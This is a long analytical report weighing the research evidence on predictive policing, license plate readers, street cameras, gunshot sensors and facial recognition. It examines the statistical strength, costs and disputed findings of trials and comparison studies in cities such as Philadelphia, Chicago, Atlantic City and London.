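The 31% reduction represents so few crimes that a dedicated car appears to be an expensive way to prevent theft. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) reports that Ratcliffe told a workshop in June 2024 that it came to three crimes over three months in three patrolled cells. Each district had three cells, so a marked car on duty eight hours a day spent roughly 230 hours for each crime prevented during its shift. That is more than ten times the Los Angeles figure, although the Philadelphia figure counts the whole shift, while the Los Angeles officers fitted the visits into spare time.

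Sources disagree on whether the fall in property crime was statistically significant. *Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, an entry on CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating programs, describes the fall as significant but rates the program "Ineffective" overall. It also reports significant increases in violent crime of 24% with marked cars and 56% with roll-call briefings. Ratcliffe and colleagues point out that violent crime was extremely rare in the forecast cells, which makes these percentages unstable. On his website, Ratcliffe warns against stating categorically that the marked cars reduced property crime, though he thinks they probably did.

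### Why small boxes make weak trials

Crime is rare in a 500-foot cell on any given day, even in one of the worst cells in its district. In a follow-up, *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) reported that the forecast cells had at least one property crime on 3.3% of days in the control districts and 1.3% in the marked-car districts. With five districts in each group and 90 days, that is about 15 district-days versus six. The 60% reduction was not statistically significant.

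Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually want at least 80%. Taylor and Ratcliffe estimated the power of the Philadelphia trial at 14% by one method and 25% by another. Even if marked cars do cut property crime by 60%, a trial like this one would miss the effect at least three times out of four.

Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015 limited the property-crime phase to three months. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated that six months would barely have increased statistical power, because the experiment randomized whole districts, and extra days in the same few districts add little information about how districts differ. If Philadelphia had been as large as London, with 46 districts in the comparison, power would have reached 32% or 63%, depending on the method. Making the patrol areas 15 times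 larger was the only single change that raised power above 80% by both methods. That calculation generously assumes that crime rises in proportion to area and that one car remains just as effective across the larger area.

A more precise forecast makes it harder to show that acting on it reduces crime. This is awkward for the companies, because the main attraction of their products is that they direct officers to a particular block. Trials would work better with larger patrol areas, but Taylor and Ratcliffe note that larger areas would also expose more residents to police scrutiny.

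### Forecasts about people

A person-based forecast directs police attention to a named individual, so a mistake can do more harm than a wasted hour of patrol. Chicago's police launched their Strategic Subject List in 2012 to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The version that researchers evaluated listed 426 people. R Street reports that by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention.

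*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders et al., 2016) evaluated the pilot by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and by examining trends over time. According to R Street's summary, the list did not reduce gun violence. People on it were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested. Police had chosen them for their estimated risk, and matching may not have removed every difference between the two groups, so some of the extra arrests might have happened anyway. Officers may also have used the list to find suspects for past shootings. Chicago ended the program in 2019, after the city's inspector general criticized its unreliable scores, poorly trained staff and reliance on arrests that never led to convictions.

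READI Chicago, a program that began in 2017, used prediction to offer services instead. It offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change how they think and react. An algorithm identified some of the men, and people such as outreach workers referred others. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues evaluated the program in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), a randomized trial of 2,456 men. Of those offered a place, 55% started the program.

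Prediction and referral together found men in great danger. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men in 20 months. The program's effect is less certain. The main outcome, an index of three measures of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the P-value was 0.13 after an adjustment for testing several outcomes. The clearest gains were among men whom outreach workers referred. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimizations by 43%, and both results remained significant after the adjustment. These gains were concentrated among the referrals whom the algorithm also rated as high risk, so human judgment and software may work better together than alone.

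Bhatt and colleagues estimated that the program saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or four to 18 times its cost, which implies that it cost around $50,000 per man. Most of the expense was in the response that made the risk score useful, since the score itself costs very little to produce.

R Street sees stronger evidence for focused deterrence, in which police directly warn the people at highest risk and the city offers them services and community support. It cites a review of two dozen evaluations, which found that most programs reduced violence.

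### The products and the evidence since 2021

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its police inspector general had found too little data to tell whether the software reduced crime. PredPol's developer, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the gunshot-detection company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought the source code for Geolitica's forecasting model. SoundThinking had already acquired HunchLab in 2018 and renamed it ShotSpotter Missions.

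In June 2024, Police Chief magazine's *Research in Brief* said that predictive policing had been "all the rage" a few years earlier. According to R Street, companies still sell forecasting, but now as part of larger packages marketed as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence." The trials of PredPol and HunchLab tested older software, and their results, good or bad, may not carry over to software built on newer AI.

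Few newer trials exist. At the National Academies workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies of place-based forecasting. He placed only six in the two strongest categories, for randomized tests in the field, and three of those six checked for displacement. The other 155 tested forecasts against past data, which can measure accuracy but cannot show whether patrols prevent crime. The six include a study of traffic crashes and another that chose hot spots partly from officers' opinions, but not the Los Angeles trial.

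In the most recent of the six trials, from 2021, Carter and colleagues sent car and foot patrols to places where a combined index of crime and drug overdoses forecast the most harm. They estimated that the cost of that harm fell by $38.60 for every 10.4 minutes of policing (P = 0.03). R Street's 2026 review cites no later randomized trial of place-based forecasting.

R Street prefers risk terrain modeling, which forecasts crime from features of a place, such as vacant buildings, liquor stores and bus stops. It cites evaluations in several cities where crime fell after agencies directed tailored measures to the places the model identified. Those measures may have caused much of the drop, since the evaluations tested the model and the response together. With this method, a city can at least see why a place is risky, which may suggest remedies other than more patrols.

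Lee concluded that forecasting can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about it. Ratcliffe argued at the same workshop that forecasting should be compared with what police do now, which has often meant a sergeant sending extra officers to whatever areas seemed bad. Software may well improve on that, but a department does not necessarily need to buy a sophisticated forecast to do so. CrimeSolutions rates ordinary hot spot policing as effective against crime overall, and Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which past crimes, which police already have on record, predicted future ones almost as well as a richer set of data.

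## Comparison studies of plate readers and street cameras

Researchers have run few good experiments on plate readers. The best trials are more than a decade old and tested readers mounted on patrol cars. The evidence on the fixed cameras that companies such as Flock now sell comes from comparison studies and before-and-after evaluations, and until 2026 most of these covered a single city. Researchers have studied ordinary street cameras for longer, and advocates of plate readers have cited that research to make up for the limited evidence on plate readers themselves.

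### Readers on patrol cars

In the first trial, *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues chose 30 hot spots in two neighboring jurisdictions and randomly assigned 15 of them to patrols by cars with plate readers. They detected no effect on car theft, according to a City Journal article by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams. With only 15 hot spots in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

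Taylor, Koper and Woods ran the second trial, reported in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012). Police with plate readers recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but car theft did not fall.

Koper, Taylor and Woods published a further analysis in 2013, based on patrols in Mesa, Arizona. A four-officer squad used readers on some stretches of road and checked plates by hand on others. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes the results. In the weeks after the patrols, drug crime fell on the routes with readers but rose by a similar amount on the routes where officers checked by hand, so some of it may have moved. Car theft and crimes against people fell only on the routes without readers. People on the street may notice officers more when they check plates by hand, which would fit the evidence that visible police deter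 crime. Some of these differences could be due to chance, though, because the study compared several outcomes.

A research brief in Police Chief draws much the same conclusion from this early work, that readers increase arrests and recoveries of stolen vehicles but their wider effects on crime and investigations are unclear. The trials are also a poor guide to a modern network, because a reader on a patrol car covers a road only while the car is there, whereas a fixed camera records traffic day and night and detectives can search the records weeks later.

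### Fixed readers, one city at a time

Koper and Lum came closest to testing whether fixed plate readers help detectives. In a 2019 study of Charlotte, North Carolina, which had installed nearly 100 of them, they examined how often and how quickly police closed cases of auto theft, theft of vehicle parts and robbery. Clearance of auto theft and robbery improved after the installation, especially where the readers were concentrated. But once Koper and Lum adjusted for differences that make some cases easier to solve, they could no longer distinguish the improvement from chance. As Reason Foundation points out, the number of cameras in an area was almost unrelated to how many cases police solved there. Charlotte also had a real-time crime center and a large network of ordinary surveillance cameras, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the plate readers.

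In Buffalo, New York, Wheeler and Phillips (2017) evaluated police roadblocks equipped with license plate readers. Violent crime at those locations fell in a simple before-and-after count, but both violent and other crime rose once they adjusted for seasonal patterns. They called the results mixed.

Atlantic City, New Jersey, looks like a much better place to find an effect, because it is on a barrier island and police could put a reader on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Technology*, compared the city's crime trends before and after police installed the readers. Shootings, vehicle theft and property crime fell, but violent crime as a whole did not. The clearance rate for shootings improved, but not by enough to rule out chance.

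The Atlantic City camera study had no comparison city, and the city launched a separate crime-fighting program in the same month as the cameras. Most types of crime were also falling nationally. Vehicle theft was an exception, so the national trend can't explain its drop in Atlantic City, though the other program might.

Some details of how police used the readers make a large effect hard to explain. One of the researchers writes in another City Journal article that the cameras often malfunctioned and covered traffic for only 61% of the hours they should have. Over two years, the department documented 72 vehicle stops following alerts, or three a month. Each stop required someone to monitor the alerts, pass them on promptly and find a free officer. Three stops a month would not catch many thieves, so if the readers did reduce car theft, they probably did so by deterring thieves or helping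 detectives later. Detectives did use the records to trace cars in drive-by shootings.

### The study of 216 agencies

Mourtgos and Adams, both former police officers, released the working paper *Automated License Plate Readers, Vehicle Theft, and Clearance* in 2026. They obtained installation records for 216 law enforcement agencies that turned on their first Flock camera between 2017 and 2023, and combined them with the monthly crime data that agencies report to the FBI. The typical agency started with six cameras and had 23 after a year. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams say they compared these agencies with 1,800 others in the same population range. Their critics put the number at 3,108, which may be the whole pool before it was restricted by population.

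The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose a city had 100 car thefts a month before it installed cameras and 120 afterwards, while thefts in similar cities rose from 100 to 135. The comparison cities suggest that the first city would also have reached 135 without cameras. Its 120 thefts are 11% below that, so the estimated effect of the cameras is an 11% reduction, even though thefts rose. Car theft surged nationwide after 2019, so some of the agencies in the study may well have had more thefts after installing cameras than before.

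Because agencies installed their Flock cameras at different times, the comparison group for an agency that started in March 2021 includes both agencies that never bought the cameras and agencies that bought them later but had none yet. The later buyers are especially useful because they, too, were the kind of department that buys plate readers. The starting dates also span several years, so a single national event is less likely to distort the result.

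The table shows the main estimates and the trend in each outcome before the cameras began operating. It draws on West's *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (2026), a critique from the Institute for Justice.

| Outcome | Change in the year after activation | Trend before activation, relative to comparison agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | -11% | Already falling for four months |
| Ratio of vehicle theft to other property crime | -5.2% | Similar |
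| Arrest rate for vehicle theft | +15.9% | Already rising for three months |

The study's main problem, shown in the last column, is that the two groups were not following parallel trends in arrests or the number of thefts before the cameras were introduced. Difference-in-differences is reliable only if the groups would have followed parallel trends without the cameras. Researchers cannot observe that, so they check the earlier trends instead.

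Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge the early rise in arrests and offer four possible explanations. Officers may have been preparing for the new system, the recorded dates may be wrong, or agencies may have tried out pilot cameras before the official start. In any of those cases, the cameras could still deserve the credit, and only the study's timing would be off. Or the agencies may already have been running a broader campaign against car theft and bought the cameras as part of it, in which case the rest of the campaign deserves some of the credit. Mourtgos and Adams say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. In City Journal, they mention the early rise in arrests but not the early fall in thefts, which West took from a supplementary table in the working paper.

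Thefts may also have fallen early on because cities tend to buy cameras after a bad year, as the agencies that bought them had more vehicle theft than the others. Thefts could have started returning to their usual level before all the cameras were installed.

As evidence of a real effect, Mourtgos and Adams point out that the reduction lasted the whole year, whereas an effect of publicity might have faded. Other property crime in the same agencies' jurisdictions did not fall nearly as much, so a general drop in crime, or a change in how people reported it, is unlikely to explain the whole result. The difference does not rule out a campaign aimed at car thieves, which would also have reduced car theft more than burglary or shoplifting.

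The ratio of vehicle theft to other property crime is more convincing evidence, because it followed a similar trend in both groups before activation. It fell by 5.2%, less than half the headline 11% fall in vehicle thefts. Together, these figures imply that other property crime fell by about 6%, unless the two estimates weight agencies differently. The working paper reports no statistically significant change in other property crime, but a 6% fall might be too small to detect. About half of the 11% could therefore reflect a general decline in property crime. The 5.2% is the safer figure to quote, though even that could partly reflect a campaign against car theft.

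### Which agencies, which crimes and whose data

Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) quotes another of West's objections, that the 11% reduction appears only when the calculation gives more weight to agencies that started with more theft. Weighting agencies equally or by population shows no statistically significant change in the number of thefts.

Weighting can make a large difference. If car thefts fall by 15% in a city with 1,000 a year and don't change in nine towns with 10 each, total thefts fall by 14%, but the average decline across the ten agencies is only 1.5%. The first figure is more useful to a federal official who wants to know how many thefts the cameras prevented, and the second to a town council deciding whether to buy some. The lack of a clear effect under population weighting is harder to dismiss, because tiny towns count for little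 in that calculation.

Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) interprets the same pattern favorably, arguing that the cameras seem to help most where car theft is worst. That is plausible, because a camera on a road that many stolen cars use will produce more matches. But places with the most theft are also where theft can drop furthest on its own after an unusually bad period, and where police are most likely to have tried several remedies at once.

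The pandemic and the "Kia Challenge," a social media trend that encouraged people to steal Kias and Hyundais, may also have affected the results. Such shocks cancel out of the comparison only if they affect both groups equally and at the same time. West argues that they may have made thefts rise and fall at different times in different places.

Flock, which has an interest in the result, supplied the installation records. The company says it did not fund the study and had no role in the design or findings apart from providing data and answering questions about its products. The researchers took the crime figures from the FBI, so Flock could not have influenced those. The installation dates are more of a concern, because the whole analysis depends on knowing when the cameras started working, and wrong dates are one possible explanation for the early changes. West's employer, the Institute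 for Justice, also has an interest because it campaigns for limits on plate readers, although most of West's criticisms rest on numbers that Mourtgos and Adams published.

The comparison agencies had no Flock cameras, but some probably had plate readers from other companies, since close to two thirds of police agencies with more than 100 officers were using some form of the technology by 2020. If so, the cameras could look less effective than they are, because some agencies that installed them were compared with agencies that already had something similar. Also, 48 of the 216 agencies did not have data from both before and after activation, so a change can be measured directly for only 168.

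The study covers only a narrow part of what advocates promise. Mourtgos and Adams chose vehicle theft because it is one of the main crimes that plate readers should deter, and they did not examine violent crime. A network that substantially raised the risk of arrest for burglars and shoplifters should have reduced other property crime too, but they found no clear reduction. The study therefore provides little support for Flock's claim that cameras can eliminate crime in general.

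### What a 16% rise in arrests amounts to

The 16% rise starts from a very low base. Police nationally cleared 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, the lowest rate for any type of offense in the FBI data. Raising that rate by 15.9% gives 9.5%, so about 13 more thefts in every thousand would lead to an arrest. The agencies that bought cameras had lower arrest rates than the comparison group, so their actual gain in percentage points may have been smaller.

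The next table starts with 1,000 thefts and applies the study's estimates. The last row is based on the 5.2% figure and the assumption that other property crime did not change.

| Scenario | Thefts | Share leading to arrest | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 1,000 | 8.2% | 82 |
| Thefts fall by 11% | 890 | 9.5% | 85 |
| Thefts fall by 5.2% | 948 | 9.5% | 90 |

In both scenarios with cameras, police arrest slightly more people than before, whereas a16z predicts fewer arrests. The estimates imply an elasticity of about -0.7 with the larger fall in thefts and -0.3 with the smaller one, compared with -2.7 in the Danish DNA study. The camera figures are rough because they assume that the cameras caused all of the rise in arrests and that thefts fell only because of deterrence. Some of the fall may have come from having more thieves in custody.

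The cameras did little to help recover stolen cars. Among vehicles that police recovered, the median time to recovery fell by 0.28 days, or almost seven hours. Across all stolen vehicles, Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable improvement. A camera helps only if the stolen car passes it with a readable plate that is already on a hot list, and an officer is free to respond. Most recovered cars turn up in other ways, either because the owner finds them or because someone has abandoned or crashed them. In Flock's customer survey, more than 40% of agencies said the company's technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area, but police might have recovered many of those vehicles without it.

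### Cameras on streets and in stations

Researchers have studied ordinary surveillance cameras for much longer. A 2019 meta-analysis by Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas pooled the results of 40 years of evaluations. Crime was about 13% lower in places with cameras than expected from the trend in comparison areas. The largest and most consistent reductions were in parking lots and garages. Cameras reduced vehicle crime and other property crime but had no significant effect on violent crime.

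Camera systems with staff who monitored the screens live reduced crime by more than systems that only recorded. But live monitoring takes labor, an expense that cheap cameras are supposed to avoid. Programs that combined cameras with other measures also reduced crime by more, though the combination makes it harder to know how much the cameras contributed.

Most of the evaluations in the meta-analysis have the same weakness as the plate reader studies, which is that officials chose where to put the cameras. Economists have looked for cases where the location or timing of cameras was closer to random. Techdirt's *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides Now Is The Time To Start Defending Flock* quotes the results of four such studies from an article by Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Cameras reduced crime by about 19% in Medellín, Colombia, by 25% in subway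 stations in Stockholm and by 20% in the parts of Montevideo, Uruguay, that received them. In China, nearly tripling the number of cameras per person reduced crime by about 10%.

The Medellín study, by Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2021), bears most directly on deterrence. The city installed cameras without increasing its capacity to monitor them, and prosecutors could not use the footage, yet both crimes and arrests fell. Since the cameras were not helping to imprison people, would-be offenders had apparently avoided them. This complicates the finding that live monitoring works better. A camera can deter people who believe that someone is watching, although they might stop believing it after years of experience to the contrary.

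In Stockholm, Priks (2015) found that cameras deterred pickpocketing and robbery, which offenders tend to plan, but not assault. Munyo and Rossi (2020) studied cameras in Montevideo that police did monitor and found an effect about the same size as in Medellín. The two cities differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that monitoring makes no difference.

### Lehman and his critics

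Lehman used this evidence in "In Defense of Flock," which The Atlantic published in 2026. He argued that cameras help police catch criminals, which reduces crime through imprisonment and deterrence, and said that this "probably" works in practice. He acknowledged that the early trials had found little or no benefit and that none of the later studies of plate readers could prove the cameras had caused an improvement. But the early trials were small and used old technology, and research abroad showed that ordinary cameras reduce crime, which he thought should give people more confidence in plate readers. He has also compiled a database of cases that plate readers helped to solve, which is evidence that they produce leads.

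Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, agreed that solving more crimes is a good way to deter them, but argued that Lehman had overstated even this modest evidence. He had mentioned a possible reduction in drug crime from the Mesa patrols but left out the matching increase on the other routes, and had cited the fall in violent crime in Buffalo without the seasonal adjustment that turned it into a rise. Reason Foundation thought he had understated the evidence only for the Atlantic City study. It concluded that the studies together provided some evidence, but not enough to justify the word "probably."

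Reason Foundation is more persuasive on the individual studies of plate readers. Its objection to the foreign research is only partly right. It says those studies measured the effect of visible cameras in bounded spaces such as subway platforms and parking lots, which is true of Stockholm but not of Medellín or Montevideo, where the cameras covered public streets. Its argument that ordinary cameras cannot search for and track vehicles as plate readers can is stronger. If a camera deters crime by being visible, a city could install one without keeping a searchable record of everybody's movements. The case for plate readers has to rest on what they add to an ordinary camera, which none of the foreign studies measured.

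Techdirt criticized the foreign studies more bluntly, but most of its objections are weaker. It objected that violent crime in Medellín had been falling for years before the cameras were installed. That would seriously weaken a simple before-and-after comparison, but it matters much less when researchers compare streets within the city, because a citywide decline affects streets with and without cameras. Techdirt also complained that Stockholm was never especially dangerous, which has no bearing on whether crime fell there. Its distrust of crime figures from China is more reasonable, because the government that installed the cameras also controls the statistics.

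The working paper by Mourtgos and Adams came out within a week of Lehman's article. They called his reading of the earlier research accurate at the time and described their study as the first evaluation of fixed plate reader networks, apparently meaning the first on this scale, since the Charlotte and Atlantic City studies also involved fixed readers. Reason Foundation accepted that their design allowed a causal interpretation, which most earlier studies did not, but still called the evidence "far from convincing or conclusive." The new paper somewhat strengthens the evidence for Lehman's "probably," but only for car theft, and by less than the 11% in the headlines suggests.

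Some of the remaining disagreement is about how much proof to require. Lehman thinks a city can reasonably keep a tool that is likely to help if it regulates the tool well. Reason Foundation wants the technology's defenders to show that it does more than a regular camera, because of what it reveals about people who are not suspects. Neither wants a ban, but Reason Foundation would require a warrant for most searches of past movements, and Lehman is skeptical of that requirement.

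Researchers could produce better evidence. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a project to study the technology's effects in several places, and Mourtgos and Adams want communities to insist on data access for independent researchers. West considers it unrealistic to assign plate readers to police agencies at random. It might be more realistic to randomize the order in which agencies that have already decided to buy them get their cameras. The agencies still waiting would form a comparison group that also wanted plate readers and was about as likely to run a campaign against car theft.

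## Studies of gunshot sensors and facial recognition

Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, and his colleagues have used more than a decade of data to evaluate gunshot sensors in two American cities. There is less evidence on facial recognition, although London's police publish an unusually detailed record of what their live cameras do.

### From a bang to a shell casing

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter, the leading gunshot sensor system, locates a shot by comparing when the sound reaches microphones on rooftops and poles. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so if one microphone picks up the shot half a second before another, the gun was about 170 meters closer to the first. That places the gun somewhere on a curve passing between the two microphones. A third microphone gives another curve, and the gun was roughly where the curves cross.

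Software and then a human reviewer classify the sound as gunfire or something else, such as a firework. If it is classified as gunfire, police receive an alert with a location and send a patrol to look for victims, witnesses and shell casings. Marks on a casing can link it to other shootings with the same gun. The system is attractive because police no longer have to rely on residents' calls, which the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* notes can be inaccurate and inconsistent. But an alert helps solve a shooting only if officers find evidence they would have missed after a 911 call and a detective can use it to identify a suspect.

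Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed about 50,000 gunshot-sensor alerts that police answered from January 2020 to May 2021, almost 100 a day, and reported that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime after only 9.1% of them. Some of the other alerts may also have been real gunfire, because a gunman may drive away and leave nothing behind, and some responses had no recorded outcome. The office also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area among their reasons for stopping or patting down people there.

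### Shootings in Kansas City and Chicago

Both cities installed ShotSpotter in 2012. In Kansas City, Missouri, the sensors covered about 3.5 square miles. In *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2023) compared the areas that had sensors with a mixture of areas that did not, weighted to closely match the sensor areas before the installation. This method, called a synthetic control, is useful when no single neighborhood is similar enough to serve as the comparison.

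Police reached the scene of gunfire faster with the sensors, and in Kansas City they collected more ballistic evidence. But shootings did not fall in either city, and police were no more likely to solve them. Residents of the Kansas City sensor area made fewer calls about gunfire, but this may only be because people who know about the sensors feel less need to call. Piza said in Route Fifty's *In some cities, second thoughts about gunshot detection sensors* (2024) that he had expected a higher clearance rate for shootings, "and we just didn't find that."

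A likely explanation is that the sensors mostly add incidents in which nobody was hurt. When a bullet hits someone, the victim or a witness often calls 911 anyway. The extra alerts take up officers' time but cannot raise the clearance rate for shootings unless police can link the casings to another case. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary of *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, Kansas City police were 15% more likely to classify a sensor alert as "unfounded" than a 911 call.

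Sensors might do better alongside street cameras, since a camera could show who fired. Piza, Connealy and colleagues (2025), in *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance*, tested this on fatal and nonfatal shootings in Chicago. Shootings near sensors and cameras differ from shootings elsewhere, so the researchers used entropy balancing, which weights the shootings in the control group to make the two groups more similar on many characteristics at once. For example, if 60% of the shootings near sensors happened at night but only 40% of those in the control group did, counting each nighttime shooting in the control group as 1.5 and each daytime shooting as two thirds would bring that group to 60%.

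Neither technology had a detectable effect on clearance, alone or in combination, for fatal or nonfatal shootings. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded factors, such as whether witnesses in a neighborhood trust the police, and a study like this can miss a small improvement. But the result matches the earlier ones, and the study tested the combination that seemed most likely to work.

Piza and colleagues did find that police solved more nonfatal shootings where Chicago had opened Strategic Decision Support Centers, where staff use the output of several technologies together. They included the centers only as a control variable, so this finding is weaker than the main result, and they recommend testing it rigorously. If the finding holds up, much of the benefit probably comes from the staff, as it seems to with monitored street cameras.

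SoundThinking replies in *Dr. Eric Piza Research on ShotSpotter* that Piza himself has confirmed faster responses and better evidence collection, and that reaching victims sooner saves lives. Faster responses would then reduce deaths rather than the number of shootings. Piza's work in Kansas City found no change in fatal shootings, but an area of 3.5 square miles has so few that the study could have missed a small number of lives saved.

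Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, announced in February 2024 that the city would drop ShotSpotter, and the contract ended that September. This could have been a useful test of the sensors, but so far the effects have been measured poorly. In May 2026 the University of Chicago sociologist Rob Vargas published a "Chicago After ShotSpotter" crime map. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026), SoundThinking objects that the map has no statistics or written methodology and doesn't account for the seasons. SoundThinking has an obvious interest because it sells ShotSpotter, but the seasonal objection matters, since shootings usually decline in winter and the sensors were shut off in the fall. Without the sensors, police will also record less of the gunfire that hits nobody, so a fair comparison has to use shootings with victims, preferably comparing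 districts that lost the sensors with districts that never had them.

The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025) is more favorable to the technology and accepts that it helps investigations. But it suggests that departments first hire enough people to answer calls and support investigators, and then consider whether the extra information is worth the price.

### How software matches a face

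Facial recognition software converts a face into a template, a set of numbers that describe its features, and calculates a similarity score for any two templates. In the live version, if a passer-by's score against anyone on a watchlist exceeds a threshold set by the police, the system alerts an officer, who reviews the match and decides whether to speak to the person (Garbett, 2026, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*). Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants police to stop using the technology.

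No threshold gets every case right, because two pictures of the same person can differ with age, lighting or the angle of the head, and two strangers can look alike. The next table uses invented figures for a day when ten wanted people and 20,000 others pass a camera.

| Threshold | Wanted people flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.64 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 |

With a higher threshold, police stop fewer innocent people but miss more suspects. A longer watchlist produces more false matches, because each added name is another person a passer-by might resemble. In a search after a crime, the software may instead rank the closest faces in a collection, so it can return candidates even when the right person isn't there. This has contributed to wrongful arrests.

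Police can count false alerts from facial recognition, because officers usually discover the mistake when they speak to the person. Counting the wanted people who pass without triggering an alert requires a staged test with people known to be on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test its software.

### Violent crime in 268 American cities

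In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), Johnson and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. They concluded that facial recognition had reduced rates of felony violence and homicide without widening racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses. The reductions were larger in cities that had adopted the technology earlier.

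Johnson and colleagues take this last result to mean that the benefits grow over time. Detectives may learn to use the software better. But the early adopters started with much less accurate software than today's, so it is a little surprising that they gained the most. Another explanation is that departments that bought facial recognition early were also quick to adopt other methods, such as crime mapping and hot spot patrols, that could have reduced violence over the same period. The study's tests for parallel trends support the comparison, but they cannot detect the effect of anything else a department introduced along with the software.

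Many studies of this type also have a statistical problem. When cities adopt a technology at different times, the standard regression partly compares new adopters with cities that already have it. If the benefits in the earlier cities are still growing, the estimate can be too low or even have the wrong sign. This error would not necessarily favor the technology, but it makes the size of the effect hard to trust. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a student thesis at the University of Virginia, uses a newer method designed to avoid the problem, and at least some of its results were not statistically significant.

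A department's adoption date is also a poor measure of how much officers used the software. Detroit's police have had facial recognition since 2017, but they ran only nine searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The decline followed stricter rules that the city accepted in a legal settlement over a misidentification. A study that classified Detroit only as a city with facial recognition would treat the two years alike, though nine searches could hardly affect the city's homicide rate. Counts of searches and the arrests that followed would make a causal claim much more convincing.

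An earlier study by some of the same researchers was less favorable. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for White people. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the later one looked at arrests for violent offenses and followed cities over time. A single-year comparison is even more likely to reflect other differences between departments that bought the software and those that did not.

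### London's live cameras

London's figures record what the technology did each day, so they don't treat adopting it as the same as using it. Officers typically park a van with cameras on a busy street for about five hours and respond to alerts on foot. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment. All had a minimum threshold of 0.64, and nearly all had more than 16,000 people on the watchlist. The table compares the totals from that list with those for 2025.

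| | 2025 | January 6 to October 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 231 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | More than 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | About 2,100 | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 12 | 17 |
| Arrests | About 1,130 | 1,496 |

The 2025 figures for deployments and arrests come from Garbett, and those for faces and false alerts come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The number of alerts is an estimate based on South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, which puts the false share of alerts at 0.56% in 2025 and 87.5% in 2020. The number of faces is also an estimate, and a person who walks past twice may be counted twice.

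Few facial recognition alerts are now false, but eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the police force as saying that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant.

In 2026, police made about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned, or one for every two alerts. Garbett objects that in 2025 officers also stopped 925 people and took no further action. The stops intruded on those people, but most of them had probably been matched correctly. The watchlists include registered sex offenders and others under court orders, and officers may have checked that these people were complying and let them go.

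The British Transport Police had much worse results from a trial of live facial recognition at London stations, which began in February 2026. By late June, they had scanned more than 330,000 faces with no correct alerts, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. At the rate in the Metropolitan Police's figures, that many faces would have produced about 200 alerts. The watchlist or the settings probably explain more of this gap than the crowd does. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the trial cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

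Nobody can work out a comparable cost for the street deployments, because the Metropolitan Police does not record the officer hours they take. It told Garbett that the number varies too much, and that it does not collect specific costs because the cameras support wider operations. In 2023 it estimated the cost of software and hardware at £500,000. The 2026 deployments lasted about 1,480 hours. If each deployment needed ten officers, each arrest took about ten officer-hours, not counting transport and paperwork. With 25 officers, it took about 25. The force says the cameras replace slower and more expensive ways of finding people. This may well be true, since officers can spend days looking for someone who has moved, but the force would have to count the hours for both methods to show it.

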